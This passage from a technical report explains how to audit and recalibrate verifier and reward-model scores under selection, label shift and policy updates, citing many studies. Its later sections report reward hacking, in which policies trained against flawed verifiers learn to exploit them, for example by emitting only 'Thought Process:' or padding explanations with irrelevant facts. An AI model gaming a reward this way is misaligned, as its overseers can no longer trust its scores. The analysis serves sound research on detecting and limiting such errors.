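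Evidence from newer language models is mixed and mostly concerns weights used for purposes other than recovering the population. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists reweighting of both whole domains and single examples among the most prominent tools for improving training data. In fine-tuning experiments, *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) found that learned example weights made performance worse when computed from raw gradients, and better when the computation took the optimizer's behaviour into account. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) changed the weights of influential examples to alter how often four language models abstained. The effects were inconsistent, and stronger weights did not reliably produce stronger effects.

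*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) comes closest to testing true probability ratios. It studied models that learn tasks such as linear regression from examples in their input, and weighted the training tasks by the ratio of a desired distribution to the actual one. Weighting had a negligible benefit for one family of distributions and a small benefit for another, mainly when the shift was large. None of these experiments measured whether inverse-probability weights make a verifier's scores calibrated, so a builder can't assume they will.

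The builder can check directly whether the verifier responds to example weights by training it twice on the same data, the second time with the weights of all correct examples multiplied by ten. An ideal verifier's log-odds would rise by ln 10, about 2.3, on every attempt. If the log-odds on held-out attempts rise by much less, the network is not responding to the example weights as the theory requires, and the builder should shorten training or regularize more.

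Another option is to discard examples from the overrepresented groups until the sample resembles the population. Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples, unlike reducing their weight, had a noticeable effect on what their networks learned. However, the builder who kept 10% of the failing incorrect attempts would have only 100 of the 685 examples left, while weighting has an effective sample size of 241. Correcting the scores after training keeps all 685, but it assumes that the network learned the probabilities in the selected data, which is not true of a network that has memorized its labels.

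## Checking calibration on unfiltered attempts

Every correction so far depends on assumptions, for example that the builder recorded the selection probabilities correctly and that the network learned the probabilities in its training data. A builder can test the result on an *audit sample* by drawing prompts at random from the target population, taking fresh attempts from the current policy at its normal settings, labelling all of them, and comparing the labels with the verifier's corrected scores. The builder keeps every prompt and attempt, including prompts that the policy always or never solves and attempts that reach the length limit.

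A held-out part of the training set can't replace the audit sample, because it went through the same selection. For example, the ideal verifier trained on one correct attempt for every four incorrect ones is perfectly calibrated on held-out data with that ratio, but not on the population. If the answer checker makes errors, the audit also needs more accurate labels than the training set. Otherwise the verifier gets credit for reproducing those errors.

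### How many attempts to label

With 400 independent attempts and a success rate of 50%, the standard error of the measured success rate is √(0.25/400), or 2.5 percentage points. Attempts at the same prompt are not independent, however. With G prompts and m attempts at each, the variance is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{G} + \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{Gm},$$

where p is the pass rate. Extra attempts per prompt shrink only the second term. In the running example, Var(p) is 0.128 and the average of p(1−p) is 0.122.

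| Prompts | Attempts at each | Standard error of the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 2.5 points |
| 200 | 2 | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 4 | 4.0 points |
| 20 | 20 | 8.2 points |

All four designs require 400 labels, but the last is only as precise as 37 independent attempts.

If the verifier's scores account for prompt difficulty, the penalty is smaller when estimating the gap between the mean score and the success rate. An ideal verifier's scores reflect the higher failure rate on hard prompts, so its errors on attempts at the same prompt are unrelated. The standard error of the gap is then 1.5 points in every row of the table. If the scores don't account for difficulty, the errors go in the same direction on all attempts at a prompt, so the penalty applies again.

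Two attempts per prompt are a reasonable compromise, because measuring how well the verifier ranks attempts at the same prompt requires both a correct and an incorrect one. In the running example, about 49 of 200 prompts attempted twice would have one correct and one incorrect attempt.

The ECE needs some allowance for chance. In the running example, even a perfectly calibrated verifier would have an ECE of about 0.03 in an audit of 400 attempts, because the observed frequencies fluctuate and the ECE counts every deviation as an error.

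### Diagnosing the cause from the errors

How the errors vary with difficulty helps identify their cause. This table compares two ideal verifiers from the running example, one trained at a ratio of 1:4 and the other on equal numbers of correct and incorrect attempts at each prompt.

| Prompts | Success rate | Mean score, trained at 1:4 | Mean score, balanced within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 77% | 65% |
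| Medium | 50% | 27% | 50% |
| Hard | 10% | 3% | 35% |
| All | 50% | 37% | 50% |

The verifier trained at 1:4 gives scores that are too low everywhere, by 13, 23 and 7 points. In log-odds, each of these gaps is the same error of −1.39. A constant error in log-odds suggests that the cause is the ratio of correct to incorrect training examples.

The balanced verifier underrates attempts at easy prompts by 25 points and overrates attempts at hard ones by 25 points. Opposite errors like these suggest that the training data was balanced within prompts or that a filter removed the easiest and hardest prompts. The errors cancel in the overall ECE because it groups attempts by score, not difficulty. A small audit can detect them if the builder checks easy and hard prompts separately. With 40 attempts at easy prompts, the standard error of the 25-point gap is about 4 points.

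Using an attempt's own label to estimate its prompt's difficulty biases the calibration check. Suppose every prompt has a pass rate of 0.5 and the verifier is perfectly calibrated. With four attempts at each prompt, one prompt in 16 has four successes and looks easy. The verifier's mean score on those attempts is 69%, so it seems to underrate them by 31 points. Prompts with four failures produce the opposite error. Grouping prompts by audit results can therefore make a calibrated verifier look miscalibrated. The builder can avoid this by estimating difficulty from a separate batch of attempts or by predicting the pass rate from the prompt's text.

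To measure errors in log-odds, the builder can fit a logistic regression to the audit labels,

$$\text{log-odds of correctness} = a + b \times \text{log-odds of the score}.$$

Perfect calibration gives a = 0 and b = 1. The verifier trained at 1:4 has a = 1.39 and b = 1. The balanced verifier has a = 0 and b = 1 on the whole sample, but separate fits give a = 2.20 on easy prompts and −2.20 on hard ones.

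A slope b below 1 means the scores are too extreme, which often happens when a network has memorized its training examples or had few of them. A slope above 1 means the scores are too close to the middle, perhaps because of strong regularization. The scale of the scores may be arbitrary for a reward model trained on pairs and tuned only for ranking. Selection can also change the slope if it depends on the content of an attempt. For example, if a teacher model accepts each attempt with probability equal to its true probability of being correct, and the builder keeps only examples where the teacher agreed with the label, the log-odds of correctness double in the kept data and b is 0.5.

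The AUC adds information that calibration measures lack if the builder computes it both over all attempts and among attempts at the same prompt. A high overall AUC with a same-prompt AUC near 0.5 means that the verifier's scores mostly reflect prompt difficulty and will be of little use for best of N. If the two are about equal, as for the balanced verifier (0.80 and 0.80), the scores probably don't take difficulty into account. Recalibration can correct for missing difficulty information but not for poor ranking within a prompt, because it normally leaves the order of attempts at a prompt unchanged.

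### Recalibrating with labelled attempts

The simplest repair adds a constant to the log-odds and leaves the slope at 1. Unlike prior correction, it estimates the constant from the verifier's actual scores, so it works even if the network did not learn the training ratio exactly. However, it needs more labels to reach the same precision. In the running example, an estimate from 400 attempts at different prompts has a standard error of 0.17 in log-odds, compared with 0.1 for the constant in prior correction. Matching that would take about 1,100 labels.

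| Fitted to the audit sample | Standard error with 400 attempts | Errors it repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept only | 0.17 | A constant shift |
| Intercept and slope | 0.17 and 0.09 | Also scores that are too extreme or too timid |
| An intercept for each of three difficulty groups | About 0.3 each | Also opposite errors on easy and hard prompts |

These figures come from calculations for an ideal verifier that needs this repair. Fitting a separate intercept for each group takes roughly three times as many labels as fitting a single intercept with the same precision. The system also needs a prediction of each new prompt's difficulty.

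Correcting only the intercept is often not enough. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) notes this problem for classifiers whose training data had different class shares from later data, and attributes it to estimated probabilities that are miscalibrated even without such a shift. Fitting both intercept and slope would still leave the balanced verifier unchanged, since its overall fit is already perfect.

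The builder should fit the repair on some prompts and test it on others. A random split of attempts would put attempts at the same prompt on both sides, making the repair look better than it is.

A builder can test a proposed correction with fewer labels than estimating a new one would take. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) describes a test that needs no sample size fixed in advance. For each new label, the builder divides the observed outcome's probability under the corrected score by its probability under the original score, then multiplies these ratios together. If the original scores are right, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. For the verifier trained at 1:4, the product would typically reach 20 after about 35 attempts. The test can confirm that the correction fits the data better than the original scores do, but it doesn't estimate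 the size of the shift.

Some uses need a threshold with a known error rate rather than accurate probabilities. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) set a threshold that limits the false alarm rate, the share of successful attempts that the system wrongly flags as failures. They point out that calibration doesn't guarantee any particular false alarm rate. In the running example, a perfectly calibrated verifier with an acceptance threshold of 0.8 rejects 35% of correct attempts.

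Their method scores an agent's work after every step. It estimates the odds of failure from the scores so far and divides them by the overall odds of failure in the calibration set, which leaves only the evidence in the scores. It then sets a threshold using the highest value that each successful attempt reached. A few hundred labelled attempts were enough in their experiments, but the minimum depends on the guarantee. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most 5%, the builder needs at least 59 successful attempts for setting the threshold.

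### Process reward models overestimate success

Some of the best evidence on calibration comes from process reward models. In June 2025, Park and colleagues found that these models' scores for unfinished solutions were far too optimistic. Their calibration set resembles an audit sample. They drew 500 questions at random from the MATH training set, sampled eight solutions to each, and had the policy continue every partial solution eight times. The share of continuations that succeeded is an estimate of the true probability of success from that point.

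The main test used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with six policies. Almost all of the error was overestimation. For the policy with the worst ECE, a distilled Qwen model, the Brier score on AIME was 0.414, of which 0.402 came from overestimation.

They correct this by fine-tuning a small part of the verifier to predict quantiles of the success probability instead of a single value. The 10% quantile, for instance, is a value that the true probability should exceed nine times out of ten. The training loss for a quantile β multiplies underestimates by β and overestimates by 1 − β, so for β = 0.1 an overestimate adds nine times as much loss as an equal underestimate. The system uses this cautious estimate to decide how many attempts to sample, because an average estimate would give too few attempts to many prompts.

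With the median prediction, the average ECE over the six policies fell from 0.168 to 0.108 on MATH-500 and from 0.377 to 0.069 on AIME. The AIME result is less impressive than it looks because the weakest policy solved only 0.4% of the problems per attempt, so a verifier can achieve a low ECE on that policy's attempts by predicting failure almost every time. A related measure that weights all score bins equally fell only from 0.41 to 0.23 on AIME.

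Park and colleagues also tried three standard recalibration methods, which reduced the error less than fine-tuning the verifier did. Each method applies one rule to all scores. This helps when the verifier overestimates everything, as it does for weak policies, but it can't correct errors that vary between questions. The fine-tuned verifier can adjust its scores based on the question and the position of the step. Fitting a separate intercept for each difficulty group is a cruder way to adjust for differences between questions.

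*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, May 2026) proposes another repair. Quantiles predicted separately can be inconsistent, for example when the 60% quantile comes out lower than the 50% one. The paper's method uses *optimal transport*, a way of turning one probability distribution into another with the least total movement of probability. It learns a curve that depends on the verifier's internal state, gives every quantile and can never decrease.

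With the same Qwen verifier, optimal transport reduced the ECE by an average of 69.5% on MATH-500 and 51.6% on AIME, compared with 47.1% and 25.2% for Ma and colleagues' own version of quantile regression. The comparison is probably biased towards optimal transport, because they used its mean prediction but the median from quantile regression, and the mean minimizes the Brier score. The MATH-500 figures also include questions they used to fit both methods, so the AIME figures are the better test. On AIME, the remaining ECE was still between 0.30 and 0.42 for five of the six policies. Ma and colleagues warn that their method depends on the original verifier ranking attempts well and is sensitive to differences between the calibration problems and later ones.

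### How much of the overestimate comes from selection

Selection may contribute to this optimism, but at least two other causes could produce a large overestimate without it.

The first is the definition of the label. *Athena* (2025) describes *hard estimation*, which counts a step as correct if at least one of T continuations reaches the right answer. Suppose the policy succeeds from a step with probability 0.25. With T = 8, the step gets a positive label 90% of the time, so an ideal verifier trained on these labels would score it 0.90. If the true probability were 0.1, the score would be 0.57. These scores would correctly predict the labels but would be much too high as probabilities of success.

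*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a paper on the Qwen verifier, compares hard labels with *soft* labels, which record the share of successful continuations. With eight continuations per step, the two worked about equally well before filtering. After a consensus filter cut the data from 3 million examples to 1.5 million, hard labels worked substantially better. The tests measured best-of-8 accuracy and the ability to find faulty steps, so hard labels could do well on them despite being unsuitable for estimating success probabilities.

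The consensus filter also selects examples, but it probably wouldn't make every score too high. If it keeps examples on which two equally informed labelling methods agree, it moves probabilities away from one half, so low ones fall and high ones rise. For example, 0.25 would become 0.1 by the formula for agreement with a teacher. The overestimates are largest on difficult problems, where success is rare, so this kind of selection would have reduced them.

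The second cause is that the verifier's input doesn't identify the policy that will finish the solution. In Park and colleagues' experiments, the budget rule based on uncorrected scores gave each of the six policies about one attempt per MATH-500 question, although their success rates ranged from 23% to 80%. Changing how training examples are selected could not make one score right for all six.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate the effect of the policy from other errors:

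$$\text{score} - q_{\text{new}} = (\text{score} - q_{\text{old}}) + (q_{\text{old}} - q_{\text{new}}),$$

where q is the true success probability under the policy that produced the training labels (old) or the policy in use (new). They trained a verifier on problems with images. On held-out examples with labels from the old policy, its errors were centred on zero. When a weaker policy continued the solutions, the scores were too high on average, even on a familiar type of problem.

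This is good evidence that a change of policy can cause overestimates on its own. It doesn't rule out selection as another cause, because the held-out examples had gone through the same selection as the training examples. A verifier distorted by that selection would still look unbiased on them. Isolating the effect of selection would require training one verifier on all the attempts and another on the selected ones, with the same policy and label definition, then checking the calibration of both on unfiltered attempts. None of these studies did that, so we can't tell from them how much of the overestimate is due to selection.

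Qiao and colleagues propose combining several reward predictions and giving more weight to the lower ones, which reduced the average ECE on four benchmarks from 0.257 to 0.186. This can reduce overestimation whatever its cause, but how much extra weight the lower predictions should get depends on the size of the overestimate, which can only be measured with fresh labels.

### Estimating the success rate without labels

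If the only error is a changed ratio of correct to incorrect attempts, a builder can estimate the population's success rate τ from unlabelled attempts. The standard method is *expectation–maximization* (EM), which alternates between correcting the scores and updating the estimate:

1. Start with the share of correct examples in the training set as the estimate of τ.
2. Apply prior correction to every score, using the current estimate.
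3. Average the corrected scores to get a new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

For the ideal verifier trained at 1:4, the estimate starts at 0.20, then rises to 0.37, 0.45 and 0.48 as it approaches the true value of 0.50.

The method assumes label shift, and a change in the mix of prompts breaks this assumption. Suppose a verifier in the running example uses both difficulty and the check and is perfectly calibrated. If the share of hard prompts then rises from 40% to 60% and the share of easy ones falls from 40% to 20%, the success rate drops from 50% to 34%. The verifier's scores are still correct, so they average 34%. But EM adjusts them as if label shift had caused the drop, which lowers them further, and it converges to an estimated success rate of about 25%.

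EM also overestimates the success rate when incorrect attempts become more convincing. If the share of incorrect attempts that pass the check rises from 30% to 50% while the true success rate stays at 50%, EM applied to the check's results would estimate that rate at 67%.

Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested EM on models that assign probabilities to a list of options the user supplies. They resampled the test examples in five text-classification datasets to change the class shares. For Jev, a commercial model, EM lowered the average ECE by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and by 1.8 points on hate speech. The changes on the other three datasets were not statistically significant.

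Labelled data helped far more than EM alone. On hate speech, EM reduced the ECE from 0.271 to 0.254, while recalibrating on labelled data and then applying EM reduced it to 0.071. These results are also a favourable case for EM, because resampling by class guarantees that the label-shift assumption holds.

The result also depended on the class shares EM started from. Jev had no training data for these tasks, so Iqbal and colleagues used its average prediction on earlier, unshifted examples as the original class shares. EM then lowered the ECE on financial sentiment from 0.107 to 0.089. Starting from the true class shares raised it to 0.172, because EM treated the model's existing bias as part of the shift. For a verifier, this suggests starting EM from the average score on held-out examples with the training ratio, rather than from the nominal ratio itself.

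A small labelled set offers a middle course. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate a success rate from a verifier's verdicts with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\hat\tau = \frac{\text{share accepted} - \text{false acceptance rate}}{1 - \text{false acceptance rate} - \text{false rejection rate}}.$$

In the running example, the check accepts 60% of attempts, so the estimate is (0.6 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3 − 0.1) = 0.5. The builder measures the two error rates on labelled attempts, where the share of correct attempts can differ from the population's. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the estimate stayed unbiased when that share changed, but several alternatives did not. Like EM, the estimate fails if the error rates change.

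The formula saves labels only if the verifier is accurate enough. In the running example, 100 correct and 100 incorrect labelled attempts give a 95% interval of about ±9 points, even with an unlimited number of verdicts. Labelling 200 fresh attempts at different prompts and counting the correct ones gives ±7 points. Lee and colleagues tested seven language models as judges on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of human preferences, and likewise found none accurate enough to beat direct labelling.

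## What changes when the policy improves

An audit sample describes only the policy that produced it, not the versions developers train later. When a policy improves, more of its attempts are correct. A pass-rate filter also keeps different prompts, because different prompts now produce a mixture of successes and failures. The remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. Of these changes, only the rise in correct attempts is label shift, which prior correction can handle.

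### A policy update in the running example

Suppose further training raises the pass rate on hard prompts from 0.1 to 0.5 and makes the remaining mistakes more convincing. The check then passes 60% of incorrect attempts instead of 30%, and still passes 90% of correct ones.

| Hard prompts | Probability correct if the check passes | Probability correct if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0.25 | 0.016 |
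| Pass rate of 0.5, same kind of mistakes | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Pass rate of 0.5, more convincing mistakes | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The old verifier still gives 0.25 to an attempt that passes the check. The odds of success on a hard prompt have risen from 1:9 to 1:1, so prior correction multiplies the verifier's odds by nine and gives 0.75. The true probability is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30) = 0.60. For an attempt that fails the check, the corrected score is too low, at 0.125 against a true 0.20. No constant multiplier on the odds can fix both errors, because the check has become less informative: a pass used to triple the odds of success and now multiplies them by 1.5. The AUC among attempts at the same hard prompt has fallen from 0.80 to 0.65.

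Correcting the scores can lead to worse decisions. With the old scores, a system that accepts attempts scoring above 0.7 rejects everything on hard prompts, and 9.2% of the attempts it accepts are wrong. With the corrected scores, it also accepts attempts on hard prompts that pass the check, and the share of accepted attempts that are wrong rises to 21%.

Even calculating the score of 0.75 requires the new pass rate on hard prompts. If nothing changed on the other prompts, the overall success rate rises from 50% to 66%. A builder who uses these overall rates to correct every score multiplies the odds of correctness for every attempt by 1.94. An attempt that passes the check on a hard prompt then scores only 0.39 instead of 0.75, while one that fails it on an easy prompt rises from 0.563 to 0.71, even though easy prompts haven't changed. The change is label shift among hard prompts but not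 in the whole population, because hard prompts now supply 30% of all correct attempts instead of 8%.

Estimating the new pass rate without labels makes the error larger, because such estimates are too high when mistakes become more convincing. The check now passes 75% of attempts at hard prompts, and applying the old error rates to that figure gives an estimated true pass rate of 75% as well. Prior correction with that estimate gives an attempt that passes the check a score of 0.90.

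### Different prompts pass the filter

Suppose the improvement multiplies the odds of success by nine on every prompt, and the builder samples eight attempts per prompt and keeps only the prompts with at least one success and one failure.

| Prompts | Pass rate, old and new | Chance that the filter keeps the prompt, old and new | Share of kept prompts, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9, 0.99 | 57%, 9% | 35%, 7% |
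| Medium | 0.5, 0.9 | 99%, 57% | 30%, 21% |
| Hard | 0.1, 0.5 | 57%, 99% | 35%, 72% |

The same rule now produces a dataset of mostly hard prompts. It also hides most of the improvement. The policy's success rate rises from 50% to 78%, but the share of correct attempts in the filtered data rises only from 50% to 59%. A builder who uses the filtered data to estimate the new success rate will therefore undercorrect the old verifier's scores.

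The old verifier has a separate problem with prompts that the old policy almost never solved. If a prompt's pass rate rises from 0.012 to 0.1, the filter's chance of keeping it rises from 9% to 57%. The old training set contained few such prompts, so the verifier's scores on them are mostly extrapolated from easier ones. Without a filter, the verifier would have had plenty of these prompts but hardly any correct attempts at them. If it relies on difficulty as a shortcut, it will keep rejecting the new policy's correct attempts. A constant correction can't make up for the missing examples in either case.

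### Stronger models make more convincing mistakes

The size of the drop in error detection has to be measured, and the main evidence comes from *Variation in Verification*. The study used 14 open-weight models and GPT-4o both to generate answers and to verify them. Every verifier judged answers from every generator, without a reference answer, on 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems.

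A strong model's mistakes come mostly from hard problems, so a simple comparison between generators would be unfair. The researchers therefore measured how often verifiers rejected wrong answers using only problems that every generator had gotten wrong at least once. For each problem, they picked one wrong answer per generator at random, repeated this eight times and averaged the results. They measured how often verifiers accepted correct answers in the same way, using problems that every generator had solved at least once.

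Verifiers accepted correct answers from stronger generators slightly more often, but rejected their wrong answers much less often. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong answers by Llama 3.1 8B and only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The pattern held in all three subject areas and for nearly all verifiers, including two that reasoned at length before giving a verdict. If a verifier rejects 17% of wrong answers, its acceptance can multiply the odds that an answer is correct by at most 1/0.83 = 1.2, even if it accepts every correct answer. At 68%, the limit is 3.1.

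The proposed explanation is that weak models make obvious mistakes. A language model searched 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic errors of calculation or fact, and missing final answers. Wrong answers from stronger generators had fewer of these flaws and were more often coherent arguments built on an early mistake, such as an overlooked case.

Label errors could account for part of the pattern, but they can't plausibly explain the whole drop from 68% to 17%. A strong model makes fewer real mistakes, so correct answers that the checker wrongly rejected make up a larger share of its recorded mistakes. If the verifier rejects 5% of correct answers, about four in five of the strong model's recorded mistakes would have to be correct answers for label errors alone to produce that drop. The researchers also used other checkers and two language models to recheck answers that their main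 checker had rejected.

Gupta and Joshi cite this drop in their survey. The drop is between two generators from different model families, judged by one verifier on one subject, not between one policy before and after training. The survey also reports that false rejections rise from 0.6% of correct answers on the easiest quarter of problems to 49.0% on the hardest. Those figures probably come from a separate analysis of GPT-4o's verdicts, which sampled 5,000 correct answers from each difficulty group. That analysis concerns the difficulty of problems rather than the strength of the generator, so a builder shouldn't read the two pairs of figures as describing one verifier.

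Training a verifier on the stronger model's own attempts may not restore its lost ability to reject wrong answers. *CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds a verifier from how a model's internal activations change during an attempt. The verifier judges the attempt by whether that change is closer to the average for 10,000 successes or for 10,000 failures. Each policy had a separate verifier built from its own attempts. On AIME 2024, the verifiers rejected 87% of wrong answers from a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 51% of those from a stronger model with 4 billion. On AIME 2025, the figures were 86% and 70%.

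Part of the drop in rejection of incorrect answers on AIME 2024 is a trade-off, since acceptance of correct answers rose from 73% to 90%. But the average of the two rates fell by about ten percentage points on AIME 2024 and by nine on AIME 2025. Outdated training data can't explain this decline. A possible explanation is that the stronger model's activations separate correct answers from incorrect ones less clearly.

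A verifier's overall accuracy can rise even as it rejects a smaller share of wrong answers. On AIME 2025, GPT-4o's verdicts on final answers were right 59% of the time for the weaker model and 73% for the stronger one, but its rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 58% to 34%. Liang and colleagues explain that a stronger model produces fewer wrong answers, so failing to reject them lowers accuracy less. Accepting every answer from the stronger model would have been right 75% of the time. On AIME 2024, however, GPT-4o rejected slightly more of the stronger model's wrong answers, 63% compared with 60% for the weaker model.

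Two other results point in the same direction but are harder to interpret. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts labeled 1,860 steps in competition solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Weaker verifiers marked nearly every step as correct. Judging by its summary scores, GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of correct steps and rejected only 14% of incorrect ones. But the problems were also harder than in earlier benchmarks, and most required open-ended solutions, so the strength of the generators may not be the main cause. In the ratio experiment by Shum and colleagues, all five verifiers had a lower AUC on the stronger of the two policies, but a stronger policy also fails different tasks.

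### Correcting for each agent's success rate

If label shift were the main problem, prior correction should make a verifier's scores transfer well from one model to another. Cao tested this in September 2026, in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, on a predictor that scores unfinished runs by coding agents. The predictor stops a run once it is at least 95% confident that the agent will succeed or fail. The data contained 4,989 runs by ten agents on the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Cao trained the predictor on nine agents and tested it on the tenth, holding out each agent in turn.

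Cao then applied prior correction using each test agent's true success rate, which a builder would normally have to estimate. The pooled gap between mean confidence and observed frequency fell from 0.106 to 0.042 for predictions of failure, but only from 0.019 to 0.017 for predictions of success.

One agent accounts for the large improvement. Of the 357 predictions of failure, 25 were about Gemini 3 Pro. It had succeeded on every run used in the test, so all 25 were wrong, and their average confidence was 96%. For an agent with a 100% success rate, prior correction sets the probability of failure to zero, which removes this error. By Cao's counts, the gap for the other nine agents was about 0.042 before the correction and no smaller afterwards.

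Prior correction left large errors for some agents. When the predictor forecast success for GPT-5 mini, its average confidence was 97%, but only 78% of those runs succeeded. The correction lowered the confidence to 93%. When the predictor forecast failure, the gap between confidence and accuracy fell only from 11.5 to 11.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 11.1 to 10.5 for Claude Opus 4.6.

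Label shift seems to be part of the explanation. Predictions of success were wrong more often for agents with lower success rates (rank correlation −0.79). Most agents also differed little after correction. When Cao left out two agents at a time and scored both with the same predictor, the median difference between their gaps was 0.018 for success and 0.039 for failure. But the errors for GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.6 persisted whichever other agent Cao left out, so differences in the predictor's training can't explain them.

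The stopping rule may contribute to these errors. Stopping as soon as confidence reaches 95% favours moments when the predictor happens to be too confident, even if the agent has not changed. The errors also did not clearly recur on a second benchmark, TerminalBench, where the predictor never forecast success for GPT-5 mini at that threshold and the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.062, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.26. The audit shows that knowing the success rate was not enough to prevent the errors on SWE-bench, but it does not show whether they arose because the agents made different kinds of mistakes or for some other reason.

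### Calibration during training

These studies compare different models, whereas *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, November 2026) follows one policy through reinforcement learning. Agnihotri and Kapoor used a judge, built by their company FuturixAI, that outputs the probability that an answer is correct. They fitted the judge's intercept and slope on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then kept it fixed while it provided the reward for Qwen3-1.7B. They also checked all 25,600 attempts against an answer key that the judge never used.

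The judge stayed reasonably well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074 and an AUC of 0.956. Its mean score remained 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true success rate throughout the 100 training steps, so the policy didn't learn to exploit it. This is good evidence that calibration need not collapse as soon as a policy trains on a verifier's scores. But the policy did not change much. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, and by the label-shift formula, a five-point rise in the success rate would move the gap by less than 0.02.

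The judge's calibration did change when Agnihotri and Kapoor used different prompts. They trained another copy of the policy on 1,758 problems that the untrained policy had solved at most three times in eight attempts. The judge's mean score on these problems was 0.28, but only 17% of attempts were correct.

Label shift would explain why the judge was too confident in the run on hard problems and too cautious in the run on the full training set. The share of correct answers was 36% in the calibration data, 17% on the hard problems, and probably much higher than 36% on the full set. Assuming normally distributed log-odds, as in the SWE-RM calculation, an ideal verifier with the judge's AUC of 0.89 on the hard problems would overestimate success there by about 0.10, close to the measured error of 0.11. The fit is worse on the full set. If the policy solved about 65% of those problems per attempt,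 the same calculation predicts scores 0.10 too low, about twice the measured gap.

Throughout the 50-step run on hard problems, the judge marked 9% to 10% of wrong answers as correct, so there is no sign that mistakes became more convincing. A second judge transferred less well. It used the same underlying language model but took its scores from the probabilities of the answer tokens. After the same calibration procedure, its scores were 0.09 to 0.13 too low on the full training set, and its ECE was 0.141.

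### Training a policy against the verifier

A policy can improve without using the verifier in training, for example when its developers train it with an answer key. Its mistakes may then become harder to spot, but the training doesn't favour mistakes that the verifier misses. When the verifier supplies the reward, training favours any answer the verifier scores highly, even if the answer is wrong.

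Such training does not always harm calibration. In an idealized version, training makes every attempt that passes the check ten times as likely relative to attempts that fail. On hard prompts, the success rate rises from 10% under the old policy to 21%, and the share of incorrect attempts that pass the check rises from 30% to 81%. A passing attempt is still correct with probability 0.25, because training scales up correct and incorrect passing attempts by the same factor. The old score is therefore still exact, and prior correction would wrongly raise it to 0.45.

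Training can't adjust each attempt separately because all of the policy's attempts share the same parameters. As a result, a wrong answer that is easy to reproduce can become common faster than correct answers that each require different reasoning. If the verifier gives a range of scores, training also pushes attempts toward very high scores, where the verifier's builder may have had few examples to check.

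Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze this mathematically for a fixed verifier that accepts every correct attempt and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of attempts it accepts and q the share of accepted attempts that are wrong. The share of correct attempts is p(1 − q), which falls during training whenever

$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}.$$

For example, if the share of attempts that are accepted (p) rises from 0.4 to 0.6 while the share of accepted attempts that are incorrect (q) rises from 0.25 to 0.60, the average reward grows by half, but the share of all attempts that are correct falls from 30% to 24%.

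A training update raises q if it increases the probability of accepted mistakes by a larger factor than that of correct attempts. Moya and colleagues split this effect into two parts. The first is proportional to q and never negative, so accepted mistakes tend to make further accepted mistakes more likely. The second depends on whether changes that favour correct attempts over rejected ones also favour accepted mistakes, and it can cancel the first. In the idealized example, both probabilities change by the same factor, so q stays constant.

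Moya and colleagues also prove that the problem can't be detected from the training record without independent information about correctness. The prompts, attempts and verdicts would look exactly the same if every accepted attempt were correct. A rising reward is therefore not enough to tell whether the policy has improved or has found more of the verifier's errors.

Experiments suggest that the direction of a verifier's errors matters a lot. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. A program could identify exactly which facts determined each decision, so the researchers could measure the true quality of every explanation while training on a flawed verifier. Before this training, the average true score was 0.731.

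One flawed checker, called "stale", lacked one of the access rules. It scored explanations 0.31 and 0.38 too low in two runs, yet the true scores rose to 0.875 and 0.840, about as high as with an exact checker (0.838 and 0.905). It did no measurable harm because it rarely ranked a worse explanation above a better one (about 4% of pairs in an audit before training). Another checker tested only whether the cited facts were enough to determine the decision and did not penalize irrelevant ones, so the policy learned to cite more and more facts. In one run, the checker's score was 0.940, but the true score had fallen to 0.667.

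These results suggest that an old verifier's low scores for an improved policy may do little harm as rewards if the ranking remains good. They don't test this directly, because the stale checker had an outdated rule set, not training data from an older policy. In a second implementation, the checker that ignored irrelevant facts again did damage, but the loss compared with exact rewards was only 0.02 to 0.10, against an average of 0.22 in the original runs.

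A policy doesn't always learn to exploit a verifier that accepts wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which incomplete program tests rewarded some wrong code, but these rewards did not become more frequent over 800 training steps. In another study, a language-model judge tended to accept answers that opened with a generic reasoning phrase, and 94% of the policy's outputs eventually consisted only of "Thought Process:". Gupta and Joshi conclude that a policy learns to exploit an error only if it can produce the text that triggers the error often enough for training to reinforce it.

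In one study of medical answers, a weak verifier credited the policy with meeting more and more criteria during training, but the undeserved share of this new credit rose from 39% to 65%. A strong verifier showed no such trend.

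## Keeping the verifier current

When a policy update makes a verifier's scores wrong, the builder can choose from five repairs, listed here roughly from those that need the fewest resources to those that need the most.

| Repair | What it requires | What it can fix | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
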